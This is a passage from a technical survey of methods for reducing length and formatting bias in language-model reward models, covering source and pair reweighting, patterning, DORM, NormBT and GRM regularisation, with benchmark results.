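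High loss can also come from bad labels. If everyone would agree on which response in each pair is better, but 30% of the labels are randomly flipped, no model can get its expected loss below 0.61. With 5% flipped, the minimum is 0.20. In the example above, the first source might have the 30% error rate and the second the 5% rate. The model could then reduce its loss by at most 0.04 on the first source and 0.15 on the second, but the rule keeps adding weight to the first.

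Corrado and colleagues address this by training a specialist model on each source first. Their method, AutoMixAlign, then weights sources by excess loss:

excess loss on a pair = max(loss of the general model − loss of the specialist, 0)

They tested two versions of it on Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model. One reweights the losses, and the other changes how often it draws from each source. The scores are averages over the helpfulness, coding and toxicity benchmarks relevant to each mix.

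| Sources | Mixed by size | Equal sampling | AutoMixAlign, reweighting | AutoMixAlign, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, coding | 35.1 | 35.5 | 41.8 | 40.2 |
| UltraFeedback, safety | 49.4 | 53.2 | 53.5 | 53.8 |
| Chatbot Arena, coding, safety | 51.0 | 45.0 | 54.4 | 53.2 |

Both versions beat both fixed ratios on every mix, although their lead over equal sampling was small on the second mix. Training all the specialists takes as much training as one ordinary run, so the total is about two runs regardless of the number of sources, far less training than a search over ratios requires.

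Resampling has an advantage when there are many sources of unequal value. Corrado and colleagues built a mix of 11 sources, one with 10,000 safety pairs and ten that were copies of the same 250-pair coding source. The reweighting version drew equally from all 11, so it saw only about 1,136 safety pairs in one pass and produced non-toxic answers at most 90% of the time. The resampling version drew more safety pairs and reached almost 100%. MORE also draws equally from every source, so it could waste computation in the same way.

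These results show that worst-source training can balance different skills, but not that it reduces bias. It may well increase bias. A specialist trained on a source that favours long answers learns to favour them too, and gets a low loss on that source. A general model without this bias gets a higher loss, so AutoMixAlign gives the biased source more weight. Newer methods that guard against more kinds of worst case have the same problem. *TPO* (2026), for example, also allows for shifts in the prompts and the preference labels, but any such method still needs outside information to tell a neglected preference from an unwanted one.

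### Choosing weights with validation data

Developers can use a validation set to choose the source weights. In bilevel optimisation, an inner problem trains the reward model on the weighted sources, and an outer problem adjusts the weights to lower the model's loss on separate validation data. The developer decides what counts as success by choosing the validation data.

In *A Tale of Two Problems*, Zhang, Oh and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to several validation goals at once. They trained reward models on HelpSteer and used its five ratings (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) as separate goals. Their algorithm multiplies each goal's validation loss by an importance the developer sets, then minimises the largest result. They put 96% of the importance on one goal and 1% on each of the others, and repeated this for each goal to produce models with a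 range of trade-offs. The algorithm covered this range better than three earlier algorithms.

The experiment doesn't test whether the chosen weights reduce style bias. Testing this would require validation pairs in which style and quality conflict, like those in RM-Bench's Hard split, because held-out pairs from the same sources share their biases.

### When every source has the same bias

No choice of source weights can remove a bias that all the sources share equally. Add a third coordinate for length bias to the earlier example, so that the gradients become (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). MORE still assigns weights of 0.2 and 0.8, and the combined gradient is (0.4, 0.8, 1). The length component is 1 under any weights, because the weights add up to 1. In MORE's terms, the bias has become part of the shared reward. If the sources differ in how strongly they favour length, weighting can reduce the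 bias only to the level of the least biased source, by giving that source all the weight. Shared length bias is common, and chosen answers were longer on average than rejected ones in all four datasets in the audit's formatting table.

Removing a shared bias requires data from outside the pool. Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025), in *One Goal, Many Challenges*, use a separate auxiliary dataset to represent each known bias. They model the labels in the main dataset as a mixture:

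P(label) = (1 − Σᵢ εᵢ) × P(label from true preference) + Σᵢ εᵢ × P(label from bias i)

Each auxiliary dataset mixes true preferences with only one bias. It can be much smaller than the main dataset, and the developer doesn't need to know the proportions εᵢ. To build the one for length bias, the team took the pairs whose answers differed most in length, labelled the longer answer as chosen, and added some ordinary pairs.

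The method, which works with DPO, has two stages. The first trains the policy on the auxiliary datasets with a different trigger phrase added to the prompts for each bias, so that the policy learns to show a bias when its trigger is present. The second trains on the main dataset, without triggers in the prompts, using the loss

−log σ( γ h(x) − β h_ref(x) + Σᵢ αᵢ h(x + tᵢ) )

where h is the log of how much more likely the policy is to write the chosen answer than the rejected one. h_ref is the same quantity for the starting model, tᵢ is the trigger for bias i, and γ, β and αᵢ are settings. Training treats the trigger terms as constants.

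These terms reduce the effect of pairs that a known bias already explains. The gradient is proportional to 1 − σ(the bracket). Suppose the first two terms sum to zero. If the length-biased policy strongly favours the chosen answer and the trigger term is 2, this factor is 0.12. If the biased policy favours the rejected answer and the term is −2, the factor is 0.88. The second pair counts about seven times as much because its label goes against the bias.

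Afzali and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B by adding biased pairs to UltraFeedback. With 30% of the data biased towards longer answers, answers from ordinary DPO averaged 407 tokens and won 36% of GPT-4-judged comparisons with reference answers. The new method's answers averaged 363 tokens and won 49%. A DPO variant designed for random label noise won 57%, but its answers averaged 450 tokens, and the extra length may have raised its win rate with GPT-4 as the judge.

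In a second experiment, the team added two kinds of biased pairs to the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, some favouring longer answers and others favouring harmful ones. Compared with DPO, the method reduced average length from 380 to 324 tokens and a harmfulness score from 2.60 to 2.21. In both experiments, the team constructed the biases itself and selected the auxiliary pairs in much the same way, so the auxiliary data matched the biases unusually well. With real preference data, a developer would first have to identify each bias and then build a dataset that isolates it. An auxiliary dataset of long, better answers would also cause the method to discount pairs in which the extra length was useful.

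## Weighting individual pairs

Weighting a whole source does not change the mix of pairs inside it. Even a source that favours long answers contains some pairs in which the shorter answer won, and a developer can make those pairs count for more by giving each pair its own weight.

### Balancing a single feature

If the longer answer won in 60 of 100 pairs and the shorter one in 40, giving each of those 40 pairs a weight of 1.5 makes the total weight of each group 60. A reward model can then no longer lower its loss by favouring length alone.

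Unequal weights make the training signal noisier. The effective sample size measures by how much. It is the number of equally weighted pairs that would give an equally precise average:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Here the effective sample size is 120² / (60 × 1² + 40 × 1.5²) = 14,400 / 150 = 96, so balancing loses the equivalent of four pairs. The loss grows quickly with the imbalance. If the longer answer had won 95 times, the other five pairs would each need a weight of 19, so a wrong label on any of them would count 19 times. The effective sample size would also be 19.

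The bigger problem is that length is partly correlated with quality. The weight of 1.5 divides the longer answer's odds of winning by 1.5 in every pair. If annotators have no length bias, the longer of two equally good answers wins half the time. After weighting, it wins 1 / (1 + 1.5) = 40% of the time. So if longer answers won 60% of pairs only because they were more complete, balancing would create a bias towards short answers.

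The right weight depends on how much of the imbalance is bias. In the earlier example, the labels favoured the longer answer in 70% of pairs, while careful judges would have favoured it in 58%. A weight of 1.69 on the pairs won by shorter answers would reduce the longer answers' weighted share of wins to 58%, and a weight of 2.33 would reduce it to 50%.

Balancing many features at once is harder still. Balancing one feature with a 70% win rate reduces the effective sample size to 84% of the original. Balancing 20 such features would reduce it to about 3%, if the features were independent and the answers in every pair differed on all of them. Real features also overlap, so correcting for them one after another can overcorrect. If every longer answer in the 100 pairs also contained a list, correcting for length and then for lists would give the 40 pairs a weight of 2.25, and the longer answer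 would win only 40% of the weighted total. A reward model can also stay biased after balancing, as it did when Singhal and colleagues balanced RLCD for length.

### How patterning sets the weights

Patterning needs no list of features. The developer specifies how the reward model's losses on some test pairs should change, and the method estimates which training pairs to weight up or down to get that change. Wang and colleagues used it on the Gemma 2 reward model with nine billion parameters whose uncorrected RM-Bench scores appeared earlier. Their training data was 74,508 Skywork pairs, and their test losses were those on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard splits. The method has six steps:

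1. Train an ordinary reward model on the unweighted pairs.
2. Sample 400 slightly different versions of it, by continuing to train with added noise and a pull back towards the original parameters.
3. Measure each version's loss on the training pairs and on the three splits.
4. Estimate from these losses how extra weight on each training pair would change the loss on each split.
5. Choose a target change for the three losses, and solve for the weights that should produce it.
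6. Retrain the reward model with those weights.

The sampling in step 2 approximates a Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over model parameters in which versions with lower training loss are more likely. The estimate in step 4 is called a susceptibility, a term from physics for how strongly a system responds to a small push:

susceptibility = −Cov( loss on the split, loss on the pair − average training loss )

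The covariance is calculated across the sampled versions. Suppose three versions have relative losses of −0.1, 0 and 0.1 on a training pair, and losses of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 on the Hard split. The covariance is 0.0067 and the susceptibility is −0.0067, so extra weight on the pair should lower the Hard loss. Extra weight on a pair makes the versions that do well on it more probable, so if those versions also tend to do well on Hard, the expected Hard loss falls.

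The susceptibilities form a matrix with one row for each of the three splits and one column for each of the 74,508 training pairs. Because there are far more pairs than splits, many sets of weights would produce the same change in the losses. The matrix's pseudo-inverse gives the set with the smallest sum of squared weight changes. The table shows an invented example with three pairs and two splits, where the target is to raise the Easy loss by 2 and lower the Hard loss by 2.

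| Pair | Susceptibility of Easy loss | Susceptibility of Hard loss | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| B | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| C | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Pair A gains weight because it moves both losses in the wanted direction, and pair C loses weight because it does the opposite. Pair B keeps its weight because it helps equally on both splits and so doesn't narrow the gap between them. Each pair's final weight is 1 + α × (change in weight), where α sets the strength of the adjustment.

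The target is a higher loss on Easy because a style bias helps on that split. But the loss also rises if the model simply becomes worse at Easy pairs, so meeting the target doesn't show that the model has lost its style bias.

Some weights come out negative. For these pairs, Wang and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers and retrained the model using the weight's absolute value. The swap is only a rough substitute for a negative weight. If the model already scores the originally chosen answer two points above the rejected one, the swapped pair affects training about seven times as strongly as the negative weight would have. The theory behind the weights also holds only for small changes, while the changes requested here were about as large as the losses themselves. The researchers say that the theory gives the direction of the change, and that the evidence for its usefulness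 at this strength is experimental.

### What patterning achieved

Wang and colleagues tried two main targets. The first used the three split losses, raising Easy by 2 units and lowering Normal by 1 and Hard by 2. The second used 15 losses, one for each split in each of five domains: chat, code, mathematics, harmful prompts that the model should refuse, and harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The table gives average accuracy over five training runs. RewardBench 2 is a general test of reward models that uses separate prompts.

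| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Three-loss target | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Fifteen-loss target | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

The three-loss target raised Hard accuracy by 14.2 points and lowered Easy accuracy by 14.0. The fifteen-loss target raised Hard accuracy by 10.2 points and lowered Easy accuracy by 5.6. Scores on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 and 4.3 points, respectively. Accuracy on Normal, where style gives no clue, barely changed with either target, so the new models relied less on style but weren't noticeably better at judging content. The 14.2-point gain on Hard is close to the 13.2 points reported for SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features inside a finished reward model.

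The averages hide large differences between domains. These are the changes in percentage points:

| Domain | Easy, three-loss | Hard, three-loss | Easy, fifteen-loss | Hard, fifteen-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | −25.0 | +36.0 | −2.0 | +12.1 |
| Code | +0.2 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +2.1 |
| Mathematics | −11.4 | +13.7 | −17.2 | +22.7 |
| Prompts to refuse | −6.3 | +2.9 | −0.9 | +0.8 |
| Harmless prompts that sound dangerous | −44.1 | +14.2 | −1.7 | +9.8 |

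The three-loss target almost eliminated the gap on chat, where the model scored 65.5% on Easy and 65.9% on Hard. It had no effect on code, where the model still scored 73% on Easy and 29% on Hard.

The three-loss weights act mainly on length. A pair tends to get less weight the longer its chosen answer is relative to the rejected one (correlation −0.23). Lists and headings also correlate with lower weights, but these correlations nearly vanish among pairs of similar length.

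Wang and colleagues tested whether a simple length weighting would do as well. It overshot badly, with Easy falling to 46.3%, Hard rising to 72.0% and RewardBench 2 dropping by 9.4 points. But their length weighting was extremely steep. In the patterning weights, one standard deviation of extra length goes with a weight about 0.13 lower on average. In the length-only version, it lowered the weight by about 2.5, some 19 times as much, for all but the pairs with the most extreme length differences. The researchers acknowledge that a different setting might work better. Developers most need a comparison with a mild length weighting, because it would require much less computation than patterning.

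### Tracing the safety failure

The three-loss target had its worst side effect on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill an enemy in a video game. The reward model should prefer a full answer to a refusal on these prompts, but its accuracy on the Easy pairs in this domain fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues searched the training pairs for refusals. They found 2,112 pairs, under 3% of the data, in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen answer was more than twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. 27% of them had negative weights, which means the method had reversed the label on hundreds of pairs that would have taught the model not to refuse harmless requests. Nearly all of the 2,112 pairs came from WildGuard, a safety dataset.

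Length accounts for only about 60% of the drop, since other pairs whose chosen answer was more than twice as long as the rejected one had an average weight of 0.56.

The researchers then set the weights of these 2,112 pairs back to 1 and retrained. Accuracy on the affected Easy pairs recovered to 83.0%, the overall gain on Hard was 14.6 points, and the drop on RewardBench 2 stayed at 1.4 points. The repaired version looks better than the fifteen-loss target, which avoided the safety failure but had a drop three times as large on RewardBench 2. The repair was possible because each weight belongs to a pair that a person can read. Someone does have to check the weights, since the problem was not visible in the overall Hard score.

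### Reusing the weights on other models

Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, and every new target requires another training run. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether the weights computed on the nine-billion-parameter Gemma model also work on other models trained on the same pairs. The table gives changes in percentage points.

| Model | Hard, three-loss | RewardBench 2, three-loss | Hard, fifteen-loss | RewardBench 2, fifteen-loss |
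|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +16.0 | −3.2 | +8.3 | −6.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +13.6 | −2.2 | +6.7 | −4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.8 | −0.6 | +1.9 | −4.8 |

The weights worked well within the Gemma family. For Llama, neither gain on Hard is clearly distinguishable from chance, and the fifteen-loss weights lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.8 points. A developer could compute weights on a small model and use them on a larger one from the same family, but shouldn't assume they depend only on the data.

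### One benchmark as both target and test

Wang and colleagues used the same RM-Bench pairs to choose the weights and to evaluate these models. They never trained on RM-Bench answers, but they chose weights to change the losses on those 1,327 prompts. Some of the gain may therefore come from training pairs that happen to help with these prompts, rather than from a weaker style bias in general. The transfer results don't rule this out, because they were also measured on RM-Bench.

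RewardBench 2 provides the only independent evidence, and scores on it fell. The fifteen-loss target, which fits RM-Bench more closely, did better on RM-Bench overall but much worse on RewardBench 2. This is consistent with overfitting to RM-Bench, but the fifteen-loss weights were also more extreme, which could also explain the result. They reversed 18.1% of the labels, compared with 5.3% for the three-loss weights.

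RewardBench 2 is not fully held out either. The researchers consulted it when choosing their targets and strengths, so the drop in accuracy could be larger on a new benchmark. It also measures general accuracy, which makes it a better test of how much patterning harms overall performance than of whether it reduced the style bias. The researchers did not use the reward models to train a policy.

A better test would be to compute the weights from half of the RM-Bench prompts and score the model on the other half, keeping all nine versions of each prompt in the same half. Scoring the model on counterfactual pairs from another team would be even more convincing, because both the prompts and the way style was varied would be different.

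With a milder target of +4, −1 and −2 for the three losses and a strength of 100 instead of 250, Hard rose by 9.2 points, Easy fell by 6.8 and RewardBench 2 fell by 0.2, which is within the margin of error. The gain on Hard was about two thirds of the main result's, but one run still showed a 25-point drop on the Easy pairs for harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

### Learning weights from validation data

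Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DORM*, use validation data to learn the weights during training. Their reward model predicts ratings instead of ranking pairs. They first give each example a starting weight based on two measurements. The model scores the example several times with different parts of its network switched off at random, and the variance of these scores is its uncertainty, u. The gap between the average score and the label, divided by the range of the scores, is its disagreement, q. Then

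starting weight = exp(u − γq)

where γ sets how heavily disagreement counts. The idea is that uncertain examples have more to teach, while an example that the model confidently contradicts may have a wrong label. In a check on HelpSteer2, close calls averaged u = 0.23 and q = 0.34, and examples with artificial noise in their ratings averaged 0.14 and 0.62. With γ = 1, these averages give weights of 0.90 and 0.62.

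As with filtering, a style-biased model would misuse this rule, by taking weight away from correct labels that favour plain answers.

The second stage adjusts the pair weights by bilevel optimisation, the approach used earlier to choose source weights. To avoid expensive second derivatives, the method trains two copies of the reward model. One learns only from the weighted training data, and the other also learns from the validation data. If the second copy has a lower loss than the first on a training example, the example agrees with the validation data and its weight goes up. A penalty keeps the weights close to their starting values.

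Zhang and colleagues trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 50,000 examples from five sources, with 3,500 validation examples. Ordinary training on all of this data scored 85.3% on RewardBench. The starting weights alone scored 86.4%, bilevel optimisation alone 89.1%, and the two together 90.2%, which rose to 91.5% with 10,000 validation examples. Each pass over the data took about 3.5 hours, up from 2.4.

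In practice, though, they gave every example in a source the same weight to save computation. The results therefore support learned source weights but provide little evidence about weighting individual examples.

They also show how much the validation data matters. One of the five sources was OffsetBias, a dataset built to reduce common biases in judges. DORM cut its weight from 0.16 to 0.06, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a sign of noisy or unreliable data. Patterning instead gave OffsetBias pairs more weight than the average Skywork pair. The methods probably differed because Patterning's target rewarded contradicting the other sources' style preferences, while DORM's validation examples came from the same five sources as its training data, so a source that contradicted the others looked like an outlier.

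DORM seems to help with random errors. In a test with a three-billion-parameter model, its lead over ordinary training grew from 2.7 points with no added noise to 3.6 points with 10,000 flipped labels, though it had a clean validation set to guide it. A policy trained on preferences from the DORM reward model beat one trained on the ordinary reward model's preferences in 61.2% of comparisons, as judged by another preference model that may have its own style biases. None of the experiments measured length or formatting bias.

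### Favouring pairs that depend on the prompt

A good answer to one question is usually a bad answer to another, so a reward model's preference between two answers should depend on the prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that it often doesn't. When they replaced the prompts in a strong reward model's training pairs with random ones, the score gaps between chosen and rejected answers stayed centred on their original values.

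They split each score gap into two parts. The prompt-free gap measures which answer the model would prefer without knowing the prompt. The prompt-related gap is whatever the prompt adds. To find the prompt-free gap, the method scores the two answers under several prompts and searches for the number that satisfies

average over prompts of σ( score gap under the prompt − prompt-free gap ) = 1/2

With two equally likely prompts, the prompt-free gap is the midpoint of the score gaps under each prompt. If the chosen answer leads by 3 points under its own prompt and by 1 under the other, the prompt-free gap is 2 and the prompt-related gap is 1. If it instead trails by 3 under the other prompt, the prompt-free gap is zero and the whole preference comes from the prompt.

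The method updates the model only on pairs with a small or negative prompt-free gap. It returns the others to the pool and can reconsider them a limited number of times. Each pair's weight is therefore 0 or 1, and it can change as the model learns. Once a model has started to favour long answers, pairs won by the longer answer tend to have large prompt-free gaps, so the method selects more pairs won by the shorter one.

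Mao and colleagues tested this on a version of SHP in which the longer answer won 80% of pairs. A one-billion-parameter model's RewardBench average rose from 50.6% to 55.8%. They then trained larger models on 300,000 pairs from Preference-700K. Accuracy rose from 72% to 82% for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and from 66% to 75% for a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. RRM, an earlier method that adds constructed prompt-answer pairs to the data, reached 77% with the Llama model and 70% with the Mistral model.

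They also used reward models trained on SHP to improve a policy and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The benchmark's length-controlled win rate adjusts for differences in answer length.

| How the reward model was used | Win rate, ordinary | Win rate, new method | Length-controlled, ordinary | Length-controlled, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 answers | 42.5% | 45.0% | 33.2% | 38.5% |
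| Best of 32 answers | 45.1% | 48.3% | 35.8% | 44.7% |
| Labelling pairs for DPO | 38.8% | 42.3% | 30.5% | 40.6% |

With best-of-32 sampling, adjusting for length lowered the ordinary policy's score by 9.3 points and the new one's by only 3.6. With DPO, the drops were 8.3 and 1.7. The new policies' scores depended less on long answers. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for patterning, because AlpacaEval was not used to set the weights and the test covers the trained policy as well as the reward model.

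A prompt-free preference isn't always a bias. A fluent answer is better than a garbled one under almost any prompt, but the method also limits how much the model learns from such pairs. It can also miss biases that vary with the prompt. If annotators overvalue lists only in answers to practical questions, part of that preference will look prompt-related. Mao and colleagues add that a reward may not divide neatly into a sum of two parts, so they use the split to choose training pairs and not to score answers.

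### Correcting for distant representations

In the gradient formula given for MORE, the size of a pair's gradient on the reward head is the model's error, 1 − σ(score gap), times the distance between the two answers' features. Xie, Bai and colleagues argue in *When Distance Distracts* (2025) that the distance distorts training. Suppose the model scores the worse answer one point higher in each of two pairs, so that the error is 0.73 for both. If the answers' features are 10 units apart in one pair and 2 in the other, the gradients have lengths of 7.3 and 1.5, so the model learns five times as much from the first pair despite being equally wrong about both.

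The effect varies by type of data. Of the four categories in RewardBench, reasoning had the smallest distances between answers and the weakest gradients, because a correct solution and a flawed one can differ by a single step. Answers in safety pairs, where one may refuse and the other comply, were much further apart. In a mixed dataset, a source whose pairs contain dissimilar answers therefore has more influence than its share of the pairs.

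The proposed correction, NormBT, divides by the distance:

weight = running average distance / (distance between the two answers + a small constant)

If the running average is 6, the two pairs get weights of 0.6 and 3, and both gradients have a length of 4.4. The running average keeps the typical weight near 1 as the scale of the features changes during training. The model already computes the features when it scores the answers, so the weighting adds negligible computation. The correction is exact only for the reward head. For the rest of the network, distance is an approximate guide to gradient size.

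Xie and colleagues trained models of two and three billion parameters on 80,000 Skywork pairs and on 80,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a pool of several open datasets. They report gains of more than 5% on RewardBench's reasoning category.

Better reasoning scores don't show that the model has less style bias, and the correction could reduce or increase that bias. Answers that differ greatly in length or format may well be far apart, in which case the correction would reduce their weight. But two copies of an answer that differ only in bold text are probably close together, so the correction would raise their weight, and even a few such pairs can create a strong preference. Near-identical answers with arbitrary labels would gain weight too. Xie and colleagues argue for using the correction on well-curated datasets, where a small distance often marks a subtle but real difference in quality.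 Pooled datasets often aren't curated that carefully, so a developer should remove near-duplicates and pairs that differ only in format before using the correction.

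## Regularising the reward model to keep the base model's language ability

Regularisation limits how far training can move the reward model from its base model. Unlike reweighting, it leaves the weight of each preference pair unchanged. The base model learned its internal features from far more text than any preference dataset contains. If those features stay usable for generating text, the reward model should be less able to fit the quirks of one dataset and should judge unfamiliar answers better.

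### How a new reward head distorts features

The argument for this approach comes from image classification. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of adapting a pretrained model to a new task. Linear probing freezes the features and trains only a new output head, while full fine-tuning trains the whole network. On average across ten datasets, full fine-tuning was more accurate on images like those in training (85% against 83%) but less accurate on images from a different distribution (59% against 66%).

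For example, suppose each input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, the pretrained model computes the feature x₁ + x₂, and the correct output is twice that. In every training example, x₂ is zero. Linear probing learns to multiply the feature by 2, which is correct for all inputs. Full fine-tuning starts with a head of 0 and adjusts the head and the feature together. With very small steps, it ends with a head of 1.25 and a feature of 1.6x₁ + x₂. The model is correct on the training examples because 1.25 × 1.6 = 2, but it multiplies x₂ by 1.25 instead of 2.

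The x₂ part of the feature never changed, because its gradient is zero on the training data. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change "feature distortion" and prove that it raises the error on unfamiliar inputs in two-layer linear networks. Stopping early doesn't help, but training the head first and then the whole network does, because a good head leaves little error to change the features. This two-step method beat ordinary fine-tuning by 10 points on unfamiliar images and by 1 point on familiar ones. The problem depends on good pretrained features and a large shift in the data. Without both, full fine-tuning can still do better than linear probing.

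A reward model also starts with a random head, so full training could distort its features in the same way. Yang and colleagues tested this by training a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on 8,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large public pool. They evaluated it on HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and on human judgments of answers to MT-Bench questions. The fully trained model scored 65.1% on HHH-Alignment, while a reward model with frozen features scored 68.8%. The two were level on MT-Bench. With 40,000 pairs, full training did better on both tests, so distortion seems to outweigh the benefits of full training only when data is scarce.

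### GRM's two heads

Yang and colleagues' remedy is the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM). It keeps the base model's language head, which predicts the next token, and adds a reward head that reads the same features. Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

total loss = (1 − α) × preference loss + α × text loss

The preference loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The text loss rises if the shared features become less useful for writing answers, so it regularises the model to preserve its language ability. The reward head is a small network with one hidden layer by default, and a single linear layer in a variant. Scoring an answer needs only the reward head, so the finished model takes about as much compute to run as an ordinary reward model.

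Yang and colleagues arrive at the text loss by imagining an adversary that searches for a policy to exploit the reward model. The reward model then has to minimise

preference loss + γ × max over policies of [ average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference model) ]

where γ and β are settings. The second term is large when some policy can collect high scores without moving far from the reference model. The derivation has four steps:

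1. The adversary's best policy, π*, has a known form. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β) and divides by a normalising factor Z, which depends only on the prompt. Rearranging gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z.
2. Substituting this into part of the preference loss makes Z cancel, because both answers share a prompt. The result is the DPO loss.
3. The most the adversary can achieve is the average of β log Z. If rewards average zero over some fixed set of answers, this equals the average of −β log(π*/π_ref) over that set.
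4. If the chosen answers serve as that set, minimising the adversary's gain means making them more probable under π*. That is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

The reward model determines π* completely. GRM then replaces π* with the language head, which is linked to the reward head only through the features they share. The derivation therefore motivates the loss but does not prove that the loss protects against an adversary.

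Yang and colleagues also tried a version without the language head, which only encouraged high scores for chosen answers. With 400,000 pairs, it raised the Gemma model's average on RewardBench from 68.2% to 69.8%, while GRM reached 71.5%. With 40,000 pairs, it lowered the average from 64.5% to 63.2%, while GRM reached 69.5%. This suggests that most of GRM's benefit comes from sharing features with a language head, but the simpler version is only a rough test of the theory because it leaves out Z, which takes a lot of computation.

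### Choosing the text loss and its weight

GRM has three variants, where π is the language head's probability for an answer:

| Variant | Text loss for one pair | Needs a reference model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ( β log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)] ) | Yes |
| DPO without a reference | −log σ( β log[π(y⁺)/π(y⁻)] ) | No |
| SFT | −log σ( β log π(y⁺) ) | No |

With 400,000 training pairs, the DPO, reference-free DPO and SFT regularisers all scored between 79% and 80% on HHH-Alignment. With 40,000, DPO scored 71.6%, reference-free DPO 76.6% and SFT 78.7%. SFT also needs the least compute, so it is the sensible default, and the GRM results below use it unless otherwise noted.

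*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a later study, offers a possible reason for DPO's weaker results. It compared reward models that have a reward head with ones that compute the reward from the language model's own probabilities, as DPO does. Both kinds were trained on UltraFeedback from the same six base models. Those with a head coped better with paraphrased or translated answers, but the others did as well or better on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues found that a reward head learns mainly through the hidden features, so raising one answer's score tends to raise the scores of answers with similar meanings, while rewards based on probabilities depend more on the exact tokens. GRM's DPO loss may therefore pull the shared features towards surface wording, but the study did not test GRM, so this is a guess.

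The weight α matters more than any other setting in GRM. If it is too small, the features can drift, and if it is too large, the model learns too little about preferences. Yang and colleagues found that 0 and 0.1 both gave worse results than values in between, and settled on 0.01, or 0.001 with a linear reward head.

The text loss is large enough to matter even at a weight of 0.01. Suppose the language head assigns a log-probability of −200 to a 200-token answer. With β = 0.1, the SFT loss is −log σ(−20), or about 20, so it adds about 0.2 to the total, compared with a preference loss that starts at about 0.69.

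The ordinary SFT loss, −log π(y⁺), would be 200 for the same answer, so it should need a weight about ten times smaller. The results with 40,000 pairs are consistent with this: the ordinary loss scored 80.7% on HHH-Alignment at α = 0.001 and 72.4% at 0.005. A developer who changes the form of the text loss has to tune α again.

### Results on unfamiliar preferences

These experiments are from 2024 and used models of up to eight billion parameters. The first table gives accuracy for reward models built on the two-billion-parameter Gemma model. The margin method requires a wider score gap when one answer is much better, label smoothing penalises overconfidence, and the ensemble averages three reward models.

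| Method | HHH-Alignment, 400,000 pairs | HHH-Alignment, 40,000 pairs | MT-Bench, 400,000 pairs | MT-Bench, 40,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen features | 66.4% | 68.6% | 69.5% | 68.2% |
| Ordinary training | 73.4% | 70.3% | 71.2% | 69.1% |
| Margin | 75.0% | 69.8% | 72.6% | 71.0% |
| Label smoothing | 72.1% | 68.8% | 71.2% | 71.9% |
| Ensemble | 76.8% | 72.2% | 73.7% | 71.1% |
| GRM | 79.8% | 78.7% | 73.4% | 73.0% |

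GRM lost little accuracy when trained on a tenth of the data. On held-out pairs from Unified-Feedback, its lead over ordinary training was smaller, at 1.1 points with the larger dataset and 2.7 with the smaller one, as you would expect if GRM mainly prevents overfitting to the training source. The poor results for frozen features show that the base model's features aren't sufficient, so training needs to change them somewhat.

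The second table gives RewardBench averages, with GRM in its linear version.

| Method | Gemma 2B, 400,000 pairs | Gemma 2B, 40,000 pairs | Mistral 7B, 400,000 pairs | Mistral 7B, 40,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.2% | 64.5% | 76.3% | 68.2% |
| Margin | 70.2% | 66.1% | 74.5% | 62.8% |
| Label smoothing | 70.6% | 61.1% | 76.3% | 72.1% |
| Ensemble | 71.0% | 65.2% | 76.6% | 69.3% |
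| GRM, linear | 71.5% | 69.5% | 79.5% | 78.3% |

The largest gain, 10.1 points for Mistral with 40,000 pairs, is less reliable than it looks. More than half of it comes from the reasoning category, where ordinary training scored 57.9% and GRM 82.5%. Label smoothing scored 79.7% there and the margin method 43.6%, so reasoning scores in this setting seem to vary widely with small changes in training. Scores also vary between reruns, as a later team that retrained GRM on Gemma with 40,000 pairs got 73.0%, compared with 69.5% originally.

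Yang and colleagues also trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on Preference-700K, the pool described at the start. It averaged 87.0% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for FsfairX, which has the same base model and training data. Reasoning again improved most, from 86.4% to 92.3%.

### Best-of-n, PPO and flipped labels

To test over-optimisation, Yang and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' gold-and-proxy method, with a seven-billion-parameter gold model and 20,000 pairs. In best-of-n sampling with up to 405 answers per prompt, the gold score of some baselines levelled off or fell after a KL divergence of about 4, while GRM's kept rising. With Mistral as the proxy's base model, GRM ended with a gold score of about 1.5, compared with 0.5 for ordinary training.

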